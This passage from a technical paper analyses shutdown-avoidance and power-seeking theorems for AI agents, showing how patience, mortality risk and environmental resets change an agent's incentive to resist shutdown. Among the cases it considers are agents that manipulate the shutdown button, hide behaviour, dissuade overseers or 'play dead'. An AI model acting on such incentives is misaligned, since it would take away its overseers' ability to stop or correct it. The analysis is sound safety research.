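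The theorem concerns preferences between histories. Thornley infers from it that patient agents will often spend time, energy and computing power on controlling the button, but whether they do also depends on how much of these resources control requires. He calls it promising to train impatient agents by giving less reward for later results. For this to work, manipulating the button would always have to take more resources than the agent is willing to spend. Every reduction in patience also makes the agent less useful. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, discusses the same trade-off.

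A dangerous world that shortened an agent's horizon would have the same side effect. An agent too impatient to resist a press of the shutdown button halfway through a long project may also be too impatient to finish it. A short horizon would be most useful to a designer if it covered the agent's tasks and little beyond them. The agent would then have little reason to secure its existence after the work was done, but it would still have a reason to prevent interruptions during the work.

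The trade-off also depends on Completeness. Thornley has explored agents that have no preference between histories of different lengths, however many facts each contains. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because adding a few facts to one history does not make the agent prefer it. Such an agent can be very patient when it compares histories of equal length, but the two-period argument still fails, because the argument requires indifference between being shut down after one period and after two.

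Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues that train agents in this way. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can extend the game by pressing a button. They learn to choose randomly between game lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they get. Thorstad objects that they keep choosing randomly even when the longer game offers far more coins. If so, designers can keep agents patient but lose performance in another way.

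### Goals that training leaves open

Turner and colleagues count possible goals in their theorems, but training rules many of these goals out. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals that remain. This training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end were both compatible with the agent's training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set.

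In the shutdown setting, the agent is in a new state from which it cannot reach any state it saw in training. One action always leads to a terminal state that represents shutdown. No state has a negative reward, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. Since the agent saw none of the states it can reach during training, rearranging their rewards always produces another training-compatible goal.

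The proof pairs goals by swapping two rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 5, and the alternative is a corridor with no reward that leads to a resting place worth 1 per step. The agent reaches the resting place one step later than it would reach shutdown. At γ = 0.6, the resting place is worth 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1.5 in total, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the rewards makes the resting place worth 7.5 and shutdown worth 1, so the agent avoids shutdown.

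The swap works for any recurrent state (one that some policy is certain to keep returning to) whose discounted visit count is above 1. This count is the expected number of visits, with a visit t steps after the choice weighted by γ^(t−1). Under this condition, shutdown can be the best choice only if its reward is higher than the recurrent state's, leaving aside goals where both are zero. After the swap, the agent can collect the higher reward more than once in discounted terms by staying on. If n recurrent states meet the condition, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n goals that favour avoiding it, with no overlap between the sets for different goals. At least n/(n+1) of the goals with a strict preference therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

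Krakovna and Kramar assume a high discount factor γ. They give no number, but the minimum follows from their condition. If the agent first reaches the recurrent state d steps later than it would have reached shutdown, and returns every m steps, the discounted visit count is γ^d/(1−γ^m). This is above 1 when γ^d + γ^m is above 1. The table gives the value that γ has to exceed.

| Extra delay d | Agent can stay in the state (m = 1) | Agent returns every ten steps (m = 10) |
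|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.835 |
| 5 | 0.755 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.894 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.967 | 0.982 |

These bounds are lower than the phrase "high discount factor" suggests. An agent with γ = 0.97 has an effective horizon of about 33 steps, yet a resting place 100 steps away can still be worth more to it than shutdown, because it can collect the resting place's reward indefinitely and the shutdown reward only once.

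Below the bound, the swap can fail. In the corridor example at γ = 0.4, the resting place has a discounted visit count of 0.67. If shutdown is worth 5 and the resting place 4 per step, the agent shuts down. It still does so after the swap, because 5 × 0.67 is less than 4.

As γ falls, the more distant recurrent states stop counting and the guarantee weakens. Suppose a corridor leads to one resting place with an extra delay of one step, nine with an extra delay of five and ninety with an extra delay of twenty. At γ = 0.95 all hundred count, so at least 99 per cent of goals favour avoiding shutdown. The guarantee falls to 91 per cent at γ = 0.85 and 50 per cent at γ = 0.6, and at γ = 0.4 there is no guarantee.

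Even then, most goals do not favour shutdown. As in the previous section, impatience removes the influence of distant options without creating a preference for shutdown. The same swap works with any state that the agent can enter for certain at its next step, because a single visit there counts as much as shutdown does. With k such states, at least k/(k+1) of goals favour avoiding shutdown at every γ above zero. This extension is not in Krakovna and Kramar's paper. In the corridor example, k is 1, so the share never falls below half.

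This result depends on how the model rewards shutdown. If the terminal state gave its reward at every step, as it does in Turner and colleagues' model, no recurrent state could have a higher discounted visit count, and the swap argument would fail at every γ below 1. The sign of the rewards also matters. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, discuss earlier work on an agent whose rewards are all negative, except for a reward of zero when it is shut down. Such an agent seeks shutdown as soon as possible. With a reward of −1 per step, staying on forever gives it a total discounted reward of −1/(1−γ), so a more patient agent would accept a larger loss to be shut down.

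### Small changes in the environment

Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment would still do so in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown by a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best achievable value reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best value does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, as long as it does not "play dead". An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe state but can be left. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the agent might then never shut down.

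The result does not assume patience. The paper's definition of the decision process does not fix the discount factor γ, and the paper mentions a high discount rate as one reason an objective might encourage shutdown. For example, if shutdown gives a single reward of 1 and work gives 0.3 per step, shutting down at once is better when 0.3/(1−γ) is less than 1, which means γ is below 0.7.

The more patient the agent, the smaller the change has to be. If each state's reward changes by at most δ and everything else stays the same, the value of any policy changes by at most δ/(1−γ). If δ is at most ε(1−γ)/4, any policy within ε/2 of the best value in the new environment is therefore guaranteed to have been within ε of the best value in the old one. With ε = 1, this allows changes of up to 0.025 per step at γ = 0.9 but only 0.0025 at γ = 0.99. By this calculation, a patient agent's willingness to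 shut down is less robust, because a small change in reward adds up over a longer horizon. The calculation covers only changes in reward and is simpler than Gunter and colleagues' measure of similarity, which also covers changes in how the environment behaves.

Gunter and colleagues also prove a result about language models, in which the policy is a fixed function of the model's input. They bound how quickly the probability of not shutting down can rise as the inputs change. This result needs no reward function, so it does not involve the discount factor. Both results compare two fixed environments, such as a test and the deployment that follows it. The agent does not expect its environment to keep changing, so the results do not show how expecting change would affect its plans.

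### Objections and replies

The main critics of these theorems do not object to their dependence on patience. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises three other challenges to Turner and colleagues. The first is that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity, and Turner and colleagues support the step from one to the other only with a conjecture. The second is that a designer could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the theorems' own way of counting, most goals would then favour entering the network and staying there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The third is that an agent acts on the rewards it has. Even if most rearrangements of those rewards favour avoiding shutdown,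 training may have made those rearrangements very unlikely.

In response to the first challenge, Turner and colleagues can say that they present the claim about resources as a conjecture. Krakovna and Kramar's paper is a partial reply to the last challenge, since it counts only goals that fit the training.

Tarsney accepts that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about its goals. His framework has no discount factor, so patience is not among his objections. In Turner and colleagues' framework, one would also need to know how patient the agent is, because the ranking by POWER can change with the discount factor γ.

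In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad asks whether the theorems show that it is hard to design a competent agent that would shut down on request when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. He notes that Thornley's First Theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone asks it to shut down. The agent may act differently once asked, just as his dog would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request is also evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, so an agent that cares about such harm may come to prefer shutdown.

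In such a case, patience can make an agent that cares about lasting harm more willing to shut down. Suppose that carrying on brings a benefit of 1 now and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the expected discounted loss is 0.1 × γ/(1−γ), which exceeds the benefit when γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent less patient than that carries on despite the request to shut down.

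Thornley's paper provides material for a reply. He doubts that designers could be confident of having trained a strong and general enough aversion to button manipulation. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its behaviour or talk people out of pressing it, and the Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent would give up a good deal to find such methods. If the aversion can be traded off against other goals, a large enough later gain can outweigh it, and a more patient agent needs a smaller gain. Thorstad answers that nobody would need to train this specific aversion unless the agent was already disposed to resist requests and cause catastrophes. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much respect for human wishes ordinary training produces. Thorstad does not discuss the Third Theorem, but his objection also bears on Pareto Indifference. An agent that respects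 requests may not be indifferent between two equally productive histories if it ignored a request in one of them.

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an AI system is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. He points out that a person who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and argues that current AI systems generalise from experience in a similar way. Krakovna and Kramar call this a simplifying assumption and ask for work that relaxes it.

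Their argument can survive some inequality between goals. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown w times as likely as any of its n partners, the probability of a goal that favours avoiding shutdown is at least n/(n+w), ignoring ties. With n = 100, this lower bound is 91 per cent when w is 10 but 9 per cent when w is 1,000. Thorstad in effect objects that w is very large, at least where someone has given good reasons for the request. The value of w also affects how much patience matters. If impatience cuts n from 100 to 10, the bound falls from 99 to 91 per cent when all goals are equally likely, but from 91 to 50 per cent when w is 10.

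## Mortality risk as a form of discounting

The argument's second premise is that mortality risk affects an agent's choices in the same way as impatience. If so, an agent at risk follows the same policies as a safe but less patient agent, and the results of the last two sections apply to it with the effective discount factor β in place of γ. The equivalence is exact in the simplest case, which requires that the agent cannot affect the risk, that nothing it did before death matters afterwards, that its utility is a sum over time, and that survivors receive no compensation for the risk.

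### Deriving the equivalence

Suppose an agent survives each step with probability 1−λ and collects nothing once it is gone. It is still there at step t with probability (1−λ)^t. If R_t is the reward it would collect at step t if it survived, its expected discounted total is

Σ γ^t × (1−λ)^t × R_t = Σ [γ(1−λ)]^t × R_t = Σ β^t × R_t

An agent that faces no mortality risk but has discount factor β would maximise the same sum. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* shows that in Markov decision processes the two values agree for every policy and every action, so the two agents have the same optimal policies. In continuous time, the weights e^(−ρt) for impatience and e^(−λt) for survival multiply to e^(−(ρ+λ)t), so the discount rate ρ and the hazard rate λ add.

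Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied games in which two players choose actions round after round. Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012), in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, describe his original version, where the payoff is the undiscounted sum of the rewards and every round has some chance of being the last. Shapley observed that this is equivalent to a game that goes on forever with discounted rewards. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, applied similar reasoning to saving. In his model, as described in Bommier's *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (2007), a consumer weights the utility of consumption at each age by a discount function and by the probability of being alive at that age.

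The effective horizon 1/(1−β) depends on both numbers:

| Discount factor γ | No hazard | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

A hazard affects patient agents most. With a hazard rate of λ per step, no agent's horizon can exceed 1/λ steps, so the theorems about average-reward agents no longer apply directly, even to an agent that does not discount at all. A small hazard has little effect on an agent that is already impatient.

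At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, β is 0.891. In the earlier example of a twenty-step corridor with ten final states at its end, the hazard lowers the share of goals that favour the corridor from 83.5 to 54 per cent. In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, a place where the agent can stay counts towards the guarantee if it is at most 458 steps further away than shutdown. The hazard reduces this limit to 19 steps.

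However, danger makes some kinds of gathering more attractive. Suppose an agent receives a single reward for finishing a task, which takes 50 steps unaided or 30 steps in total if the agent spends the first 10 collecting tools. Collecting tools is better at every β below 1, because the reward comes sooner. With a hazard of 10 per cent per step, it also makes the agent about eight times as likely to survive to the end (4.2 against 0.5 per cent).

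### Hazards that change with age

If the hazard varies over time, the discount rate at time t is ρ + λ(t), and no single β describes the agent. *Yaari's LifeCycle Model in the 21st Century* (Milevsky, 2011) uses a standard mortality curve on which the yearly hazard is 0.8 per cent at age 65, 6.7 per cent at 85 and 32 per cent at 100. A person on this curve discounts the step from 85 to 86 more heavily than the step from 65 to 66. A machine that tends to fail early or not at all discounts early steps more heavily than later ones. The power-seeking theorems assume a constant discount factor, so they apply only approximately to agents whose hazard varies.

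Halevy's *Diminishing Impatience* (2005) proves a precise version of this for people who stick to their plans. Such people mind a given delay less when it is further in the future if and only if the hazard falls over time. The hazard includes both death and the risk that a promised payment never arrives. Someone might doubt that a stranger will pay 110 dollars in a year, and so take 100 dollars today. The same person might prefer 110 dollars in eleven years to 100 in ten, because a stranger who is still keeping promises after ten years is probably reliable.

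A single payment is lost whether the recipient dies or the payer defaults. The two risks differ when a plan includes several payments, because a living recipient who loses one payment can still collect the others.

### Hazards of unknown size

An agent may believe that the hazard is constant without knowing how large it is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this uncertainty changes the shape of discounting. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k) × e^(−λ/k). Its chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

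∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

This weight is hyperbolic and falls much more slowly than an exponential one. The table compares a known hazard of 0.1 with an unknown hazard whose mean is 0.1, with no other discounting.

| Time t | Weight, known hazard | Weight, unknown hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.500 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.091 |

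The weights on distant rewards come almost entirely from the possibility that the hazard is low, because if it is high, the agent will probably be gone by then and its plans for that time will not matter. The total weight of all future time is therefore infinite when the hazard is unknown (the right-hand column), but only 10 when it is known. Adding a discount rate of 0.01 reduces these totals to about 20 and 9.

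The same holds for other beliefs about λ. Because e^(−λt) is convex in λ, spreading an agent's beliefs more widely around the same mean always raises the probability it assigns to surviving to any later time. An unknown level of danger therefore shortens an agent's horizon less than a known level with the same mean, which weakens the second premise for agents in unfamiliar environments.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* includes a small test called Pathworld, in which an agent chooses among paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. Each episode has its own hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. By the formulas above, an agent that knows the hazard is 0.05 should take path 3, which has nine steps. If the agent knows only the distribution, paths 4 and 5 tie for best, with 16 and 25 steps.

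In the experiment, an agent trained with hyperbolic weights estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002. Agents with a single discount factor had errors of at least 0.566. The advantage depended on the agent having roughly the right beliefs about the hazard. When the experimenters drew the hazard from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235 and the best exponential agent's was 0.266. The agent makes only one decision per episode, so the test does not show how its plans would change as it survived.

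An agent that learns from its own survival becomes more patient. If its beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the hazard rate it expects after surviving to time t is k/(1 + kt). For k = 0.1, this falls from 10 per cent at the start to 5 per cent at t = 10. If the agent can collect either 10 units at t = 10 or 16 units at t = 20, these are worth 10/2 = 5 and 16/3 = 5.3 at t = 0, so it plans to wait. At t = 10, its chance of surviving another ten steps is (1/3)/(1/2), or two thirds, so the later reward is worth 10.7 and it still waits. An agent that instead restarted the discount function 1/(1 + kt) at t = 10 would value the later reward at only 8 and take the 10 units.

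Halevy proves that, in his model, an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans if and only if its pure time discounting is exponential, whatever the pattern of the hazard. He also explains how people's impatience could diminish even though human mortality rises with age after childhood. People do not know how frail they are, and each year they survive is evidence that they are robust. If this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing, the hazard they expect falls.

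It is less clear whether Sozou's mechanism explains much of human impatience. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that the mechanism assumes people value a delayed reward at its expected value, which leaves no room for a dislike of waiting. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend the theory to people who are not risk-neutral and who doubt that they will receive a promised payment. They find that someone who discounts time exponentially can look like a hyperbolic discounter, typically more so if they are more tolerant of risk. Artificial agents that maximise expected reward satisfy the expected-value assumption by construction.

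### Hazards that the agent's choices affect

*A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) notes that Shapley's analysis also extends to games whose chance of stopping depends on the current state and the players' actions. When that chance depends on the state, each state has its own discount factor. The weight on a later reward is then the product of the factors for all the states on the way to it, as *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) sets out.

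An agent that may die before reaching a reward still discounts, but it need not be short-sighted. Suppose two routes lead to the same reward. One takes five steps with a 5 per cent risk of death at each, and the other takes ten steps with a 1 per cent risk at each. An agent with a single discount factor below 1 always prefers the shorter route. The agent at risk of death prefers the longer one, because it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the reward that way, compared with 77 per cent by the shorter route.

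### What the agent leaves behind

The equivalence holds even if destruction has a nonzero value, as long as that value is the same whatever the agent did before. The possibility of destruction then adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The effect of mortality risk on shutdown avoidance depends on whether destruction leads to the same outcome as shutdown. Suppose a terminal state gives a reward of U at every step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, and the agent could instead stay in a state that gives M per step. If a hazard merely moves the agent to the terminal state early, staying on is worth (M − U)/(1 − β) more than shutting down now, where β is the discount factor γ multiplied by the chance of surviving each step. The hazard changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so the agent prefers to avoid shutdown for the same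 goals as it would without the hazard. With γ = 0.99, a hazard of 10 per cent per step reduces the difference from 100 × (M − U) to about 9.2 × (M − U), so the agent will give up much less reward to avoid shutdown.

If destruction instead brings a reward of zero, and an agent that has shut down is safe from it, shutting down is worth 100U and staying on is worth 9.2M. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, about 95 per cent of goals then favour shutdown. The result reverses because shutdown is treated as a safe state that keeps giving reward. Anyone modelling how danger affects the incentive to avoid shutdown has to decide which description is more realistic.

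Bommier's models can treat mortality risk as equivalent to discounting because they assume that people do not care about consumption after their death. People who leave bequests, such as a parent who saves for a child, do care about what happens after they die, and so does an agent whose goal concerns a lasting state of the world. For example, an agent that wants a forest to be standing in fifty years has a reason to plant trees even if it expects to break down next year, whereas an agent that only wants to look at trees has no such reason.

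Let θ be the share of a benefit that continues without the agent and that its goal still counts. The weight on a benefit at step t is then

γ^t × [ (1−λ)^t + θ × (1 − (1−λ)^t) ]

The total of these weights is θ/(1−γ) + (1−θ)/(1−β), a weighted average of the horizons with and without the hazard. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, it is 9.2 steps for θ = 0, 18 for θ = 0.1, 55 for θ = 0.5 and 100 for θ = 1. Even a modest share restores a good part of the horizon, and if θ is 1 the hazard makes no difference. (The formula follows from the definitions above and does not come from the bequest literature.)

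A hazard can give such an agent a reason to invest that it would otherwise lack. Suppose the agent can either do a job itself, earning 1 unit per step for as long as it survives, or build a machine that does the job half as well but never fails. The machine starts one step later, and the agent's goal counts the machine's work as much as its own. With γ = 0.99 and no hazard, doing the job itself is worth 100 units and building the machine is worth 49.5, so the agent does the job. If the agent faces a 10 per cent hazard per step and the machine faces none, the agent's own work is worth only 9.2 units, so it builds the machine. The choice changes at a hazard of just over 1 per cent per step. Once the machine is running, the agent also loses less if it is shut down.

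### When utility does not simply add up

Yaari's consumer adds up the utility of each moment of life. Bommier objects that this rules out a plausible attitude to risk, which economists call temporal risk aversion. Suppose a person has two periods to live. One lottery gives a good period and a bad one in random order, and the other gives two good periods or two bad ones with equal probability. Both lotteries give a one-half chance of a good period at each date, so a person who adds up utilities without discounting is indifferent between them. A temporally risk-averse person prefers the first because it rules out a life that is bad throughout.

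For lives of length T, Bommier replaces the discounted sum of utilities with

U = φ( ∫ u(c(t)) dt ), taken from 0 to T

where c(t) is consumption at age t and φ is an increasing function. If φ is concave, extra utility matters less in a life that already contains a lot of it. Timing has no importance of its own, so a person who knew when death would come would not discount at all. A person who does not know might die young, and the worst such life would be one that was both short and poor. Consuming early guards against this. When u is positive, the discount rate therefore exceeds the hazard rate, and it rises with the concavity of φ.

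Mortality at later ages has the opposite effect, because it reduces what a person would lose by dying now and so leaves less to insure against. In the additive model, by contrast, a change in the hazard at one age changes the discount rate by the same amount, and only at that age.

In Bommier's model, the effect of mortality risk on discounting depends on when the risk rises. If φ(x) = (1 − e^(−ax))/a, and the hazard λ and utility u are constant, Bommier's formula reduces to a discount rate of λ + au. Suppose λ is 1 per cent a year and au is 3 per cent, so the Bommier consumer's rate is 4 per cent. An additive consumer with the same hazard and a time preference of 3 per cent has the same rate. If the hazard doubles permanently, both rates rise to 5 per cent. If it doubles only for a moment, the additive consumer's rate during that moment is 5 per cent, but the Bommier consumer's is 8 per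 cent. If the hazard is still 1 per cent today but is about to double permanently, the additive consumer's current rate stays at 4 per cent while the Bommier consumer's falls to 2.5 per cent, so future danger can make a person more patient now.

Bommier's historical calculations also show a large difference between the models. He starts with a thirty-year-old American who has a discount rate of 4 per cent under 1937 mortality rates, then applies the mortality rates of later years. By 1960 the discount rate falls to about 3.75 per cent in the additive model, and to about 2.3 and 2.1 per cent in his two alternative models, which use different functions φ. After 1960 the discount rate in the alternative models rises slightly, although people live longer, because most of the improvement in mortality is at older ages.

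These figures illustrate the models but do not test them. Bommier proves that data from people who all face the same mortality cannot favour the additive model over his, as long as the additive consumer does not prefer later rewards for their own sake. Comparisons between groups with different mortality are more informative. He cites two American studies in which groups with higher mortality had higher discount rates, and the difference in discount rates was much larger than the difference in mortality. His model predicts this, but the groups also differed in income and education, which may affect impatience directly.

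Agents in a Markov decision process have additive utility by definition, so Bommier's criticism affects not the theorems but their application to agents whose goals concern a total or a final outcome, such as those in Tarsney's decision trees. If such an agent gains less from each further unit of success, a hazard can change its behaviour by more or less than the formula for β implies.

### Compensation for survivors

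The analysis so far assumes that the agent's investments earn the same return however dangerous its world is. Yaari also considered a consumer who can buy fair annuities, which pay their owner only while the owner is alive. If 100 people each put in $1 at zero interest and ten die, the 90 survivors receive about $1.11 each. In general, a fair annuity multiplies the ordinary return by 1/(1−λ) for those who survive, and in continuous time it pays r + λ instead of the interest rate r.

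To see what this does to saving, compare the cost and benefit of putting aside one unit of consumption. The cost is the marginal utility of consumption now, u′(c_t). The benefit comes one step later and only to a survivor. With an interest rate of i per step and no annuity, the best plan satisfies

u′(c_t) = γ × (1−λ) × (1+i) × u′(c_(t+1))

Suppose u′(c) = c^(−σ), where a higher σ means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption. Taking logarithms and writing each factor as a continuous rate gives a growth rate of consumption of (r − ρ − λ)/σ. The hazard therefore tilts consumption towards the present. With a fair annuity, the return is (1+i)/(1−λ), so the survival probability cancels and the growth rate is

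(r + λ − ρ − λ)/σ = (r − ρ)/σ

Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, reach the same conclusion in discrete time. With fair insurance, the survival probabilities that reduce the value of future consumption reduce its price equally. Barro and Friedman therefore reject the older view, which they trace to Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk and Arthur Pigou among others, that an uncertain lifetime is itself a reason to prefer earlier consumption.

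Milevsky calculates the effect for a retiree aged 65 with 100 dollars, an interest rate of 2.5 per cent and σ = 4. Without an annuity, the retiree spends 4.61 dollars in the first year, 4.01 at age 85 and 2.98 at 95. A retiree who puts the whole sum into an annuity spends 6.33 dollars every year and gives up only the chance to leave a bequest, which matters to some people. Milevsky's model also allows a return of r + ξλ, where ξ is between 0 and 1. Spending then grows at a rate of (r − ρ − (1−ξ)λ)/σ, so compensating for half of the hazard removes half of its effect on growth.

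Mortality affects how much people accumulate even with full compensation. Bommier compares the mortality rates of 1950 and 2000 for an additive consumer who can buy annuities and stops earning at 60. Consumption grows at the same rate under both, but wealth at retirement is 14 per cent higher under the 2000 rates because the consumer has more years of retirement to fund. In his alternative models, the increase is 26 to 28 per cent.

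Annuities also cannot protect investments that are lost when their owner dies. In Barro and Friedman's model, a consumer can buy human capital, meaning skills that raise income in every period of life. At a zero interest rate, the consumer invests until the last unit raises income per period by 1 divided by life expectancy. If life expectancy halves, the last unit must raise income per period by twice as much. Mortality risk therefore still discourages investment in skills, even when it does not affect the preference between consuming now and later. The same would apply to an artificial agent's investments in abilities that no other agent could take over.

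An agent can receive compensation for a hazard without a formal annuity. Suppose a danger destroys each agent with probability λ per step but leaves its resources intact, and the survivors divide those resources in proportion to what they already hold. Each survivor's holdings then grow by a factor of about 1/(1−λ) per step. If reward is proportional to resources, this growth cancels the hazard, and the agent values resources as it would in a safe world. Equal shares would not have this effect, because an agent would get no extra return for holding more. If the danger also destroys the resources, the survivors gain nothing, and the agent discounts by β.

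Mortality can similarly cancel out in evolutionary biology when it is the same at every age. This contradicts the common hypothesis that high mortality favours organisms that reproduce early, since those that wait may die first. Suppose one type has 4 offspring at age one and then dies, while another has 10 offspring at age two. If a fraction s of individuals survives each year at every age, the early type multiplies by 4s per year and the late type by √(10s²), or about 3.2s. The early type therefore grows faster whatever the mortality rate. Higher mortality makes waiting riskier, but it also slows population growth, which reduces the advantage of having offspring sooner.

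The result changes if crowding keeps the population constant by killing newborns. The type with more expected offspring over a lifetime, before losses to crowding, then wins. This number is 4s for the early type and 10s² for the late one, so the late type wins when s is above 0.4 and the early type wins when it is below. A rise in yearly mortality from 20 to 70 per cent would then favour early reproduction, as the hypothesis predicts. If crowding instead raised mortality equally at all ages, the early type would win at every s, so mortality would again make no difference.

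## When a changing environment acts like mortality risk

The argument's third premise is that environmental change is a hazard, because it can destroy the value of what an agent has built up. But an agent usually outlives such a change. If a town closes a street to traffic, a shop there may lose its passing customers, but its owner can still move, sell the stock or open a café. Whether change acts like mortality risk therefore depends on what it destroys.

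### Resets

A reset is an event after which the agent's prospects no longer depend on what it did before. Suppose that at each step, with probability λ, a flood carries a robot back to its starting point and washes away everything it has built. Let C be the expected value of starting again. The robot's optimal value in state s is then

V(s) = R(s) + γ × [ (1−λ) × max E[V(s′)] + λ × C ]

where the maximum is over the robot's actions. C covers everything the robot will earn after the flood, and nothing the robot does beforehand can change it. The flood therefore adds the same amount, γλC, to the value of every action. Let β = γ(1−λ), and subtract the constant γλC/(1−β) from V. The remainder, W, satisfies

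W(s) = R(s) + β × max E[W(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation for an agent with discount factor β in a world without floods, so the two agents have the same optimal policies. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the robot's effective planning horizon is about 9 steps, although it never dies.

Forestry offers an example, since an owner who loses a stand of trees to fire can replant. In *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing and commercial thinning* (1991), Reed and Apaloo show that if thinning does not affect the risk of fire, the problem of how to thin a forest reduces to one without fire but with a higher discount rate. Suppose that the value of the timber is proportional to the square of its age, replanting is free and the discount rate is 2 per cent a year. Without fires, the owner does best to fell the trees at about 80 years. A 1 per cent yearly risk of a fire that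 destroys everything raises the discount rate to 3 per cent and lowers the best age to about 53. The owner then holds less standing timber, as the third premise predicts.

Resets do not have the same effect on the incentive to avoid shutdown, because an agent still running after a reset can keep earning reward. Suppose shutdown is permanent and gives no reward, while an agent that stays on earns an average of 1 unit per step, both before and after each flood. At γ = 0.99, staying on is worth 100 units however often floods come. With a 10 per cent risk of death per step, it would be worth only 9.2. If the agent earns 0.2 units per step now but expects 1 per step after the next flood, staying on is still worth about 93 units when λ = 0.1. Resets reduce the incentive to avoid shutdown only if they also switch an agent that has been shut down back on.

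Resets also shrink differences in POWER between states. They add the same amount to the value of every state, so states have the same ranking as they would for an agent with discount factor β in a world without resets. In the first section's example, a state with two options had 0.167 more POWER than a dead end. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the difference falls to 0.014, because the agent now leaves the dead end at the next reset.

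### Resets when the agent does not discount

The equivalence also holds at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Let g be the highest achievable average, and let h(s) be the extra reward that the agent eventually collects by starting in s instead of at the restart point. Since h is zero at the restart point, the reset term disappears and

g + h(s) = R(s) + (1−λ) × max E[h(s′)]

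This is a Bellman equation with discount factor 1−λ and g subtracted from every reward. An agent that does not itself discount future rewards therefore acts as if its discount factor were 1−λ.

For example, suppose that after each reset the agent can either stay where it is and earn 0.6 per step, or spend one step earning nothing and then earn 1 per step until the next reset. Staying earns an average of 0.6 per step and moving earns 1−λ, so the agent moves only if λ is below 0.4. Without resets, it would move.

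This reduction is well known in the theory of Markov decision processes. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, credit it to Ross, who assumed that the process moves to one particular state with probability at least α, whatever the current state and action. The equivalent discounted problem has discount factor 1−α. If the probability of moving to that state is 0.1 under one action and 0.3 under another, only the shared 0.1 acts as discounting. The extra 0.2 remains in the problem as an ordinary consequence of the second action.

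Gubenko and Štatland weakened Ross's assumption to what Feinberg and Huang call a "minorization" condition. Under this condition, there is a fixed probability that the next state is drawn from the same distribution, whatever the current state and action. The agent can therefore restart in many different states, as long as its earlier choices do not affect which one.

Feinberg and Huang's theorem applies whenever there is a state that the agent reaches within K steps on average, from any starting point and under any policy. The equivalent problem can then have discount factor 1−1/K, but its rewards and transition probabilities also differ from the original ones, and these adjustments can cancel the discounting completely. Suppose a reset comes exactly every ten steps, so that K is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. The adjusted rewards and probabilities then give all ten steps the same weight.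 An agent that knows when the next reset will come has no reason to value the second step more than the ninth, although it avoids projects that would pay off only after the reset. A scheduled reset therefore gives the agent a deadline without making it favor earlier rewards, as a reset that may come at any step would.

Resets also make it harder to apply Turner and colleagues' theorems on average-reward agents. These theorems require that the two sets of cycles being compared share no states with the remaining cycles. With random resets, every policy keeps returning to the restart point, so this condition fails unless the two sets include every cycle that could be uniquely best for some goal. All states also have the same POWER at γ = 1, because where the agent starts doesn't affect its long-run average reward.

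### Advantages that partly survive

Most changes destroy only part of what an agent has. Suppose an advantage, such as owning a machine, adds b units of reward per step. With probability λ per step, a change strikes and leaves a fraction κ of the advantage, called the carry-over. The present value A of the advantage then satisfies

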